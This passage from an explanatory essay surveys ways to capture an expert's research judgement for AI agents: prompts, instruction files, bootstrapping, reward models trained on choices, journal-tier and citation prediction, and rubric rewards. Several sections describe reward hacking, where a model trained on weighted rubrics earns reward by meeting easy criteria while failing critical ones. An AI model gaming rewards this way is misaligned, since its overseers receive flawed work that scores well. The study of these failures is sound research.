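The agent could use this method with the researcher's past verdicts as the tasks. If the feedback is "rejected, because the instruction gives away the label", the reflecting model can turn that reason into an instruction. If the feedback is only "rejected", it has to guess the reason, just as a model does when it infers principles from preference pairs. The method also keeps any instruction that raises the score, including one based on a surface cue.

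Code review produces a lot of feedback, since developers react to automated comments all day. Greptile, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, described in 2024 how it tried to stop its product from making trivial comments. Instructions didn't work because they also reduced the number of important comments. Examples of good and bad comments didn't work either, because the model picked up their superficial features. The company then stored the comments that each team had voted down and blocked any new comment that closely resembled at least three of them. According to Greptile, the share of comments that developers acted on rose from 19% to more than 55% within two weeks.

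This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the result is plausible. Trivial comments have similar wording ("consider adding a docstring"), so a similarity search can find them without using the reasons people rejected them. This kind of filter would help much less with research proposals, where a fatally flawed proposal and its repaired version can differ by one sentence.

### Feedback that spreads too far

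A model that follows an instruction can still apply it in the wrong places. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this in *RLVF*, using feedback such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. A model with this feedback in its prompt may also drop emojis from messages to friends. To prevent this, they had a language model invent situations where the feedback applies and others where it doesn't, then fine-tuned the model to change its behaviour only where the feedback applies. The fine-tuned model followed the feedback about as well as a model with the feedback in its prompt, and it overgeneralised about 30% less.

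Models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one would probably handle the emojis correctly. But the sentence in that example states its scope, while the senior researcher's "this won't work" doesn't, and even a careful reason may leave it out. GPT-5.4's response to the strict prompt shows that a newer model can still take a general instruction to an extreme. The invented situations are also useful without fine-tuning. Before adding an instruction about lie detectors to the prompt, the agent could write ten proposals that the instruction should affect and ten that it shouldn't, then ask the researcher to check a few borderline ones.

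### When instructions pile up

A researcher who explains one rejection each working day will produce about 250 instructions in a year. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each to include a particular word. At 500, the best model followed 68% of them. Models tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones.

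Including a word is about as simple as an instruction can be, and newer models should do better. But small failure rates compound. A model that follows each of 50 instructions with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, follows all 50 only 36% of the time. The researcher's instructions also interact, unlike a list of words. For example, an instruction to add more controls conflicts with one to reduce the budget, so the prompt has to specify which takes priority.

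Software projects have run into the same problem with instruction files. Many now keep a file, often named AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads before it starts work. It may explain how to run the tests, which style to use and which designs the maintainers don't want. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) had several agents attempt real programming tasks with and without such files. The files tended to lower the share of tasks the agents completed and raised the cost by more than 20%.

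The agents had generally obeyed the files, which encouraged them to run more tests and read more of the code. Much of this extra work was unnecessary for the task. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that developers should include only the minimum requirements. In another 2026 study, however, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues compared runs on 124 pull requests from ten projects and found that the median run took about 29% less time when the agent had the project's file. The effect evidently depends on the project and on what the file contains.

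Neither study measured whether maintainers would have preferred the results. A line such as "we don't accept new dependencies" may prevent a rejection even if it doesn't change the number of tests an agent passes, or lowers it. Testing whether an instruction file conveys the maintainers' judgement would require showing them agents' changes made with and without the file, without telling them which are which.

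### When a prompt is the better choice

A prompt is the better choice when the reason is clear and the prompt doesn't have to include many others. It takes a few minutes to write and needs no training data. The senior researcher can also read it and correct mistakes, which they can't do with the parameters of a fine-tuned model. For example, they might object that the agent wrote "lying" when the point was about instructions in general.

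Judgement written into a prompt is also easy to undo. The agent can delete the line about cost once the budget grows. When an expert's criteria drift, editing a sentence is much easier than retraining a model that learned from verdicts the expert no longer stands by. Personal preferences, like the chemists' tastes in ring structures, can go into a separate prompt for each person.

The developer can test each instruction by running the model on the same proposals with and without it. These proposals should include the repaired lie-detector study and the study of distorted scores, because an instruction that catches every flawed proposal may also reject sound ones like these. The developer can remove any instruction that changes no verdicts, which keeps the list short enough for the model to follow.

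Prompting helps less when the expert can give verdicts but no reasons. The developer can still include the verdicts as examples, but most models tested on TASTE predicted the next verdict only slightly better than chance after seeing 90 judged proposals.

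## Training on choices without stated reasons

A developer can also train a model on an expert's verdicts, adjusting its parameters until its choices match the expert's. The expert doesn't have to state reasons, so the method suits a researcher who has seen many probing studies fail but can't explain their judgement further.

### A model of the judge

Psychologists did this with simple statistics long before language models. The study that Kahneman and Klein cite, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinicians. Each clinician had used personality-test scores to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced the ratings. He did not use the real diagnoses to fit these formulas, but on average the formulas' correlation with the diagnoses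 was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians' own ratings. Replacing a judge with a model of the judge is called *judgemental bootstrapping*.

The formulas gained from being consistent but lost any real insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg's equation compares the two effects:

model's lead = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is how closely the formula reproduces the clinician's ratings, and Rₑ is how closely the best formula for the real diagnoses reproduces them. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors. For the average clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The model gained 0.072 by dropping everything a weighted sum couldn't reproduce, including all the inconsistency, and lost 0.046 because some of what it dropped was valid. In one of the seven groups of patients, C was 0.19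 and the clinicians beat their models.

Averaging has a similar effect. It removed most of the noise from the 29 clinicians' ratings, so modelling the mean rating brought no further improvement. The mean had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the model of it had a correlation of 0.33.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found only one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, against 72% for the models of their judgement. This result reversed after Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat the loan officers they were based on.

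Dawes explains the pattern by saying that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the recorded features did predict survival.

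The weights given to each cue may matter little. An equally weighted sum of three admissions measures correlated 0.48 with later ratings of graduate students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement, though the committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes (1972) had already reported, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that even linear models with random weights could beat real judges. So a model that outperforms an expert hasn't necessarily learned anything distinctive about how that expert weighs the evidence, and the expert's main contribution may have been the list of cues.

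### Learning a score from pairs

Bootstrapping requires someone to choose the cues and express them as numbers. A research proposal is prose, and the cue that matters may be one that nobody has thought to record. A reward model has to find its own cues in the text, and developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula from earlier:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is a candidate's score, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The training loss for one choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

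loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the senior researcher prefers the lie-detector study with the control to the original, but an untrained reward model scores the control version 0.2 and the original 0.7. The model therefore gives the researcher's choice a probability of 0.38. Training raises the control version's score and lowers the original's in proportion to the probability the model gave the original, which is 0.62. If we treat the two scores as directly adjustable and use a step size of 0.5, each moves by 0.31.

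| | Score with control | Score of original | Probability of the researcher's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| After the step | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

If the model had already favoured the control version by three points, each score would have moved by only 0.02. Surprising choices therefore change the model most, including those the expert made by mistake.

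The loss handles inconsistency much as Goldberg's formulas do. If the researcher chooses A over B eight times out of ten, the average loss is lowest when A's score is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher than B's. Ranking the two by score then puts A first every time.

In practice, training adjusts the reward model's parameters, which also changes the scores of similar proposals. The loss doesn't specify which similarities should count. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights, one for data in which the instruction doesn't predict the label and one for mentioning a control. The version the researcher chose has both features and the original has neither, so training raises both weights equally. Once the gap between the two versions' scores reaches two points, each weight is 1. A study with clean data and no mention of a control now scores 1, and so does a study with the original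 flaw and an irrelevant control, although the researcher would easily choose the first.

### The chemists' choices

*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023) is an early example of this kind of training. In the study, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis compared pairs of molecules from a public database. The researchers wanted quick, intuitive answers, so they kept the question vague and asked only which molecule the chemist would follow up in an early search for a drug.

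In two trial rounds, all the participating chemists judged the same 200 pairs of molecules, plus 20 repeats. Kappa for agreement between chemists was 0.40 in one round and 0.32 in the other, while kappa for agreement with their own earlier choices was about 0.6. The researchers took this as a sign that there was something to learn. In the main study, they showed each pair to only one chemist and treated all 35 chemists as a single judge. This let them cover more molecules, but the resulting score reflects pooled preferences and can't show where one chemist would disagree.

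The researchers trained a small neural network with the loss described above. On the scale used earlier for probes, where 0.5 is chance, it reached 0.60 after 1,000 pairs and over 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still improving. No standard chemical property correlated above 0.4 with the learned score. The closest was QED, a widely used formula for how drug-like a molecule is. The researchers conclude that the score captures something the existing measures miss. However, they compared the properties one at a time, so a combination might account for more of the score.

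Some molecules scored poorly even though they had passed Novartis's own list of unwanted structures, which supports the researchers' conclusion. When the researchers looked at these molecules, they could describe the problem only loosely, for instance as a mix of flexibility and too many features, and they doubted that written rules could cover every such case.

Another test was less clear. The learned score was much better than QED at separating approved drugs from molecules that a computer had generated by combining atoms. But the drugs were also larger than the generated molecules, and after the researchers adjusted for size, QED worked well among smaller molecules. The learned score kept its advantage mainly for molecules with more than 30 non-hydrogen atoms.

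The researchers also used the score to guide a program that designs molecules. They had to stop the program when its scores reached the edge of the range seen in training, because beyond that it produced strange or chemically invalid structures. Chemists at Novartis now use the score to filter long lists of candidates, which is safer because the score did not guide the design of those molecules.

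The chemists' quick choices also left out much of what they know. *The Chemical Imitation Game* (2026) notes that an experienced chemist considers whether a molecule is affordable to make, how the body will break it down and whether it can be patented. A model trained on quick choices between two structures can learn about these factors only to the extent that they influenced the choices.

### Journal tiers as labels

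Few organisations can ask 35 experts for thousands of choices, but academic fields have decades of recorded publication decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, labelled each paper's idea by the journal that published it. With experts' help, they sorted the journals of eight fields into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model rewrote each paper as a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal.

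They then fine-tuned fairly small models to read a pitch and output its tier as a single word. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples, and the test papers all appeared after June 2025. The best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Guessing would give 25%, and two leading models given only a prompt averaged 34.3% and 30.9%.

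Management was the only field with human judges. Gong and colleagues recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches, and 174 junior researchers. The test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models with a prompt, on average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, on average | 31.7% |
| Experts, on average | 36.2% |
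| Best of the 11 prompted models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 40.3% |
| Majority of the juniors, on the 103 pitches without a tie | 40.8% |
| Majority of the experts, on the 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% |
| Four directly fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model was one of the smallest, with 4 billion parameters. The prompted models rated pitches too highly, and six of the 11 put none in the lowest tier. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in the same tier.

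Gong and colleagues' explanation of the result recalls Goldberg's averaged clinicians. The experts in Gong's study barely agreed on tiers, with a kappa of 0.047, and other studies of peer review also find low agreement. But the noise partly cancels out over the thousands of decisions a field makes across many years, and the fine-tuned models learned from those accumulated decisions.

The fine-tuned models were also more accurate when they were more confident. Across the eight fields, they averaged 94.6% accuracy on the 10% of pitches they were most confident about. The experts' confidence hardly differed between their right and wrong answers. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to reviewers.

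### Does writing out the reasoning help?

The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote out its reasoning before naming a tier. It earned full reward for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring one and nothing if its reasoning supported a different tier from its answer. It did much worse than the models that named a tier without writing out their reasoning first. Gong and colleagues connect this with Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment, where people made worse judgements after writing down their reasons. GPT-5.5 also gained nothing from reasoning at length, scoring 31.2% with it and 32.3% without.

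But a model that reasons can still learn taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge entirely by reinforcement learning. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them in writing and predicts which has more citations. They trained it on 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date and drawn from 2.1 million papers. A test answer counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

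The largest of the newer models they trained improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its very low starting score suggests that it had often changed its answer when the papers were swapped, so part of its gain probably came from becoming consistent, as in bootstrapping.

Tong and colleagues didn't train a version without reasoning for comparison, and Gong and colleagues tried only one reinforcement-learning set-up in one field. The two tasks also differ, because choosing between two papers doesn't require knowing where one tier ends and the next begins. A developer who has an expert's verdicts without reasons should probably try direct fine-tuning first, since it is cheaper. The eight-field experiment cost about $80 in fees, plus 72 hours of processor time.

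### Predicting a proxy

Both projects train models on an outcome and then test them on the same kind of outcome, whereas in bootstrapping the model learns only from the judge. Models trained on outcomes had beaten experts before. In Goldberg's study, a formula based on the real diagnoses correlated with them at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians. But the clinicians were trying to predict the diagnosis itself, while journal tier and citations are only proxies for a good idea.

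The 48 experts and the fine-tuned models were answering different questions. Gong and colleagues asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea, then scored the ratings against the tier of the journal that published it. An editor who correctly saw a good idea in a paper from a minor journal would have been marked wrong. The fine-tuned models had also seen thousands of examples of which ideas end up in which tier, while the experts had to guess where the boundaries were. The experts agreed much better on the rough order of the pitches than on the exact tiers.

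In a second test in the same study, which no experts took, models had to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right on 84.3% of 300 pairs. GPT-5.2, which had placed only 31.0% of single pitches in the correct tier, was right on 78.7% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning on 76.0%. The prompted models could evidently rank pitches much better than they could place the cut-offs between tiers. Fine-tuning still helped, but far less than the four-tier results suggest.

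Where a paper appears also depends on how well its authors carried out the idea. Gong and colleagues accept that this limits how accurate any judge of ideas can be, but argue that it affects all the models they compared equally. It may not, because a fine-tuned model can learn which kinds of study tend to be well executed, while a prompted one gets no such training. Gong and colleagues say the pitches leave out methods, but their examples mention a two-by-two experiment and a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

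The models might also recognise a journal by its subject. The lowest tier includes specialised journals and journals mainly from other fields, so an unusual topic could reveal the tier. Gong and colleagues reply that models without fine-tuning would then do better than chance. This isn't convincing, because fine-tuning is how a model would learn which topics go with which tier.

Their other checks are more informative. When they shortened the pitches to 40–60 words, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The two models had done about equally well on the main test, but the smaller one had apparently relied on details of the longer text. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 still scored 46.7% on the new papers, compared with 58.3% when the same model was trained on recent ones.

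Gong and colleagues object to using citations as a label because they take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. To test for some of these influences, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, from the same quarter and subfield, and separately compared papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. Training also raised the accuracy of the largest newer model from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training period, and from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores.

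The result on review scores is the best evidence that Scientific Judge learned more than how citations accumulate. But reviewers also like fashionable topics, and their scores are themselves opinions. In one published example, Scientific Judge ranked a paper on a training algorithm above one on synthetic data, giving "citation momentum" and the short life of data methods as reasons. The ranking matched the citation counts, but the reasons concern how much attention a paper will get, not whether the work is sound.

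This difference matters a great deal for the lie-detector proposal. A paper reporting near-perfect detection of instructed lies could appear in a good venue and collect many citations, and its abstract might not mention that the detector could get the label from the instruction. A model trained on venue or citations could then learn to approve the study that the senior researcher rejects. When experiments can show which idea worked, their results make better labels, as with the benchmark results that Wen and colleagues used.

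The problem grows when a developer uses the learned judge as a reward. Tong and colleagues trained a second model to propose follow-up studies. It wrote several ideas for each paper, a small version of Scientific Judge compared every pair, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. Three leading language models picked the trained model's ideas over the original model's for 81.5% of the test papers. But the figure was 73.0% when the reward came from the same small judge before it was trained on citations, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that training. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out the ideas.

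### One researcher's taste

Journal tiers and citations reflect what a field rewards, but a particular researcher may want something else. Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to separate individual preferences from the field's in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026). A language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth. One set of weights turns the scores into a general preference, and a correction for each researcher adjusts the weights and may add conditional rules.

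Later evidence helps train the general part. A "teacher" model receives the outcome of a piece of research, identifies why a "student" model misjudged the proposal, and revises the student's scoring guide and rules. The revisions can't mention the outcome, and the system keeps them only if they improve predictions on other proposals. When the student judges a new proposal, it receives only information that was available at the time.

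Seven researchers in quantum computing each made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. The score is the share of choices predicted correctly in both orders, with confident choices counting for more.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 choices in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Best competing method | 0.642 |
| General preference only | 0.680 |
| With weights adjusted for each researcher | 0.679 |
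| With adjusted weights and personal rules | 0.693 |

The general preference accounted for nearly all of the performance. Personalisation added 0.013, equivalent to about one more correct choice among the 70 in the test. Individual differences were still real. Two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the personal rules recovered more of these conflicts than adjusted weights alone. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to learn much about one person.

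The "general" preference is also at best an indirect measure of what the field thinks, because its labels came from a panel of language models that had seen the later evidence. When Fan and colleagues replaced this preference with Scientific Judge, the score after personalisation fell to 0.644, so the starting point matters when there are few choices to learn from.

The system was more useful in practice than the small gain suggests. Twenty researchers from several fields explored proposals with both it and a version of the same language model that had their history in its prompt. When the two systems ranked proposals differently and the researcher engaged more with one proposal, that proposal was the personalised system's choice 68.4% of the time. Engagement included inspecting, refining or adopting a proposal, so the figure measures interest, not the quality of the research.

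None of the six criteria covers whether the proposed method would work. The system would have to represent the senior researcher's objection to the lie-detector study as a conditional rule and learn that rule from a few choices.

### What stays hidden in the weights

Some models of expert choices are easy to interpret. Each of Goldberg's formulas has 11 weights, and the models that Kutchukian and colleagues built showed that one chemist mainly looked for larger molecules while another judged mostly by polarity. But psychologists called such formulas *paramorphic*, meaning that they reproduce a judgement without describing how the expert reached it. The cues a neural network uses are hidden. The Novartis researchers averaged the scores of molecules that shared a fragment and found that long carbon chains scored badly and common drug components scored well. The chemists' reasons can still only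 be guessed from these patterns.

A model's written reasoning is no substitute for the experts' reasons. Tong and colleagues rewarded Scientific Judge only for the right answer, so its training did not require that answer to come from the reasoning it wrote.

Unstated reasons are also hard to correct. When the senior researcher's criteria change, the developer has to collect new choices and train again, and may not notice that some of the old labels were wrong. A field's standards also change. The management model trained on older papers rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have, because the leading journals had since become harder to get into.

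Training a reward model only on choices gives people no way to specify when a reason stops applying. If the researcher rejected a dozen studies over cost, the model will keep marking down similar ones after the budget grows. It may also mark down studies that measure the effect of instructions, unless some of the training pairs include such studies.

The developer can supply part of the missing information by choosing the pairs carefully. In the example with two weights, the agent could ask the researcher to compare the study with clean data and no control to the flawed study with an irrelevant control. When the researcher picks the first, training raises the weight on clean data and lowers the weight on mentioning a control. As with other contrast cases, the agent has to think of both possible reasons before asking.

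## Training on stated reasons and rubrics

When an expert can say why they rejected something, a developer can train a model on the explanation as well as the verdict. Suppose the senior researcher rejected the lie-detector proposal because the instruction reveals the label. The developer could train the model to write out that reasoning, or score its answers with a rubric based on it. They could also explain the underlying principle in training documents.

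### Imitating an expert's reasoning

Zou and Xu fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 100 explanations from their BC Protocol interviews, in which an expert talked through decisions in fiction. They tested it on 20 questions, each offering a better and a worse option at the same point in a story. For each question, they used the model's probabilities to measure how much more strongly the context favoured the better option. The average rose from 14.4 to 23.9 after fine-tuning (p = 0.041). On 20 factual questions it fell slightly, but not statistically significantly.

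This is weak evidence. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven points during training and reported the one with the lowest p-value. Only one of the other six p-values was below 0.05, at 0.049. They also used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The literary score did rise at all seven points, so the effect may be real. But Zou and Xu wrote the questions themselves. They also didn't train a second model on the expert's verdicts alone, so the gain could have come from the verdicts, or just from training on text about fiction.

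The model got worse on two other measures. It became steadily worse at predicting the wording of 11 explanations that Zou and Xu had held back from training. It also gave lower probabilities to the real continuations of 20 published literary passages, and the drop was slightly larger than for factual texts. Zou and Xu had planned this second test as a check that didn't depend on their own questions. They say training narrowed the range of text to which the model gives high probability, without harming its ability to choose between options. That is possible, but it fits badly with their argument that a model that learns to recognise good writing must also learn to produce it, and they didn't test the model's own writing.

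Part of the problem is that basic fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce everything the researcher writes. If the researcher writes 200 words ending in "reject", the verdict is only one of those words. The model could pick up the researcher's vocabulary and hesitations without getting better at finding flaws.

Zou and Xu also leave out judgements such as "this sentence doesn't read right", because nobody can turn them into reusable reasoning. This is sensible, but it removes the judgements that experts find hardest to explain. More usefully, they suggest checking the model's probabilities before asking the expert. If the model already rejects studies whose instructions give away the label, more explanations of that flaw would be wasted. The expert should instead explain cases where the model is undecided or confidently wrong.

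### Turning a verdict into criteria

A rubric separates an expert's reason from the expert's wording. In *contrastive rubric generation*, a language model reads a chosen and a rejected candidate and writes criteria that distinguish them. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for a large collection of preference pairs. Their model writes "hard rules", which come straight from the task (such as a length limit), and "principles", which describe less explicit qualities of a good answer. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the model picks the candidate that was originally chosen.

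Suppose the pair consists of the lie-detector study with the control, which the senior researcher accepted, and the original, which they rejected. The model might write the three criteria in the table below. As with the earlier rubrics, a new candidate's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Each *w* is a weight, and each *s* is 1 if the candidate meets the criterion and 0 if not. The weights here follow *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which gives critical criteria 3 points and optional ones 1.

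| Criterion | Weight | Version with the control | Original | Brief study with clean data | Detailed flattery study with the original flaw and an irrelevant control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction doesn't predict the label | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The study includes a control | 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The proposal describes its data in detail | 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
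| **Score with equal weights** | | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All three criteria recover the researcher's verdict on the original pair, so the filter can't identify the two that are surface cues. The weights put the two new studies in the right order, but one pair doesn't give a model enough information to choose weights that favor the critical criterion. An agent trained on this score could also get 0.4 for any flawed proposal by adding a control and more detail. If the researcher has stated the reason, the developer can delete the other two criteria.

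The filter can also pass a useless rubric, because a judge that would have picked the winner anyway will still pick it after reading that rubric. Tests of inferred principles have the same weakness.

### Rubrics compared with plain judgements

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, add a step in which a model assesses each response separately, quoting the passages that support its assessment, before it writes criteria based on the differences. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to images. A model proposes five rubrics for each pair, revises those that don't reproduce the human verdict and discards any it can't fix. It then merges the rest into one rubric for the whole task.

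The simplest test is to give the same judge the same pairs with and without a rubric.

| Study | Judge | Accuracy without a rubric | Accuracy with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenRubrics*, average of ten tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| *CDRRM*, average of three benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 85.8% |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, choices between generated images | GPT-5 | 72.4% | 76.1% |
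| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the same choices | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 78.3% |

In the first row, the judge used criteria written by a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Nearly half of the average gain came from a single test of following precise instructions.

The gain in the second row is larger, but it depends on how the model wrote the criteria. When a model wrote them in one step, without assessing the responses first, accuracy rose only to 79.0%. CDRRM's rubric generator also reads both responses before writing. In one example, a criterion forbids responses that stop mid-sentence, as one of the two did. The generator had already identified the fault, so its rubric is closer to a reason for one verdict than to a standard set in advance.

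These rubrics seem to help most where surface cues mislead. One of the three benchmarks tests whether length and elaborate style bias judges' scores. On its hardest part, the 8-billion-parameter CDRRM judge scored 81.1%, compared with 46.6% for a reward model of similar size trained only on choices. The two started from different base models, but the gap is very large.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and judge with them, and it averaged 70.1% on their ten tests. The best competitor of similar size scored 61.7%, and their base model scored 57.7% when prompted to write and apply rubrics without this training. Neither comparison shows how much the rubrics added to the training, because neither includes the same model trained on the same pairs without rubrics. For scientific and medical questions, existing reward models supplied the verdicts,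 so those rubrics explain a reward model's preferences rather than an expert's.

Generated rubrics can also make a judgement look more complicated than it was. Most of the existing rubrics that Liu, Yan and colleagues examined had at least seven criteria. Deleting some criteria at random and retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points, so some of the listed criteria may have played no part in the verdict.

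### Rubrics as a training signal

A rubric that helps a judge may still be a poor reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues used their judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its average on two general benchmarks from 41.0 to 48.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 47.9, so the rubrics added little there. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, training raised an image generator's score on one test of following prompts from 0.66 to 0.80, but an image editor's score on another rose only from 4.35 to 4.43. These comparisons are with the models before training, so they don't show how much the rubric contributed beyond the judge's own preferences.

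Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared several rewards on the same 32-billion-parameter model, using scores from two parts of ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult requests.

| Training signal | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Reward model, with a penalty for length | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics for rewritten questions | 76.5 | 58.9 |

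Rubrics for the original questions left the model slightly worse than before. Zhang, Feng and colleagues blame questions as broad as "explain machine learning", which have so many good answers that the criteria become vague. They rewrote such questions as specific scenarios with a determinate core answer, and the same kind of reward then worked much better. (Without the length penalty, the reward model's score on hard prompts collapsed to 25.8 because the answers grew too long for the test.)

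They also distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them from criteria that rely on the judge to supply it. A judge can easily check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. Checking whether an explanation is "scientifically accurate" requires the judge to know the science. The criterion "the design is sound" has the same weakness.

General criteria raised a shopping assistant's helpfulness score from 55.1 to 58.7, and criteria written for each question raised it to 67.6. However, these specific criteria need more work from the expert, or a model that can write them reliably.

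### When criteria depend on each other

Zou and Xu object to any method that scores each criterion separately. They argue that in fiction, a character's psychology affects the logic of the plot, which affects the tone, and that a weighted sum leaves out these interactions whatever the weights. Criteria can also interact in research. A small sample may be fine in a cheap pilot but a serious flaw in a study meant to settle a question, so no fixed number of points for sample size suits both.

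*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses 75,859 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference to predict a reviewer's overall rating from their scores on separate criteria. The prediction can take any shape as long as a better criterion score never lowers the rating, and an adjustable penalty pulls it towards a weighted sum. Predictions for new reviews were most accurate with no penalty and least accurate with a pure weighted sum. How much a better score on one criterion raised the rating depended heavily on the other scores.

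Weighted sums can still be useful. Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, because the gain from consistency outweighed the loss from ignoring interactions. But those formulas rated patients, who had no reason to change in response to the scores. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, so a model trained on a weighted sum will tend to find the cases where the sum differs from the expert's judgement.

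*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one such problem, *compensation*, in which a response that fails a critical criterion recovers the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose the rubric for the lie-detector pair gains two more criteria worth 1 point each, for including a timeline and for citing related work. The flawed flattery study meets both and now scores 4/7 (0.57), while the brief study with clean data meets neither and drops to 3/7 (0.43). The flawed study now scores higher even though the critical criterion still has the largest weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) adds that overlapping criteria reward the same quality more than once.

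Even a sensible weight may not have its intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that judges separate good from bad candidates more sharply on some criteria than on others. If an LLM judge's scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 on one criterion but only from 0.4 to 0.6 on another, the first has four times as much influence when both have the same weight.

### Vetoes, groups and learned combinations

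The most direct remedy is a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted score by a gate that is either 0 or 1:

reward = gate × weighted score

The gate closes if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. With a veto on the first criterion, the flattery study scores 0 and the brief study still scores 0.43.

Vetoes have drawbacks too. If every proposal the agent writes fails the essential criterion, they all score 0 and the agent can't learn which was closest to acceptable. A single mistake by the LLM judge can reduce a good proposal's score to 0. The criterion would also need the exception for studies that measure the effect of instructions.

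Other methods represent the dependence between criteria more precisely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping criteria so that a response earns points only if it meets all of them. The researcher could require both a control and an explanation of which fault it addresses, so that an irrelevant control would earn nothing. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the checklist with a graph of how the criteria depend on each other, and adjusts each score accordingly. A developer could also learn how to combine the criteria from an expert's past ratings, as *Learning What Evaluators Value* does with reviewers, but this needs many scored examples from the same expert.

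OpenRubrics, CDRRM and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* have the judge read the whole rubric and make one decision, instead of adding up scores for each criterion. The judge can then account for interactions between criteria, but it can also fill gaps in the rubric with its own preferences.

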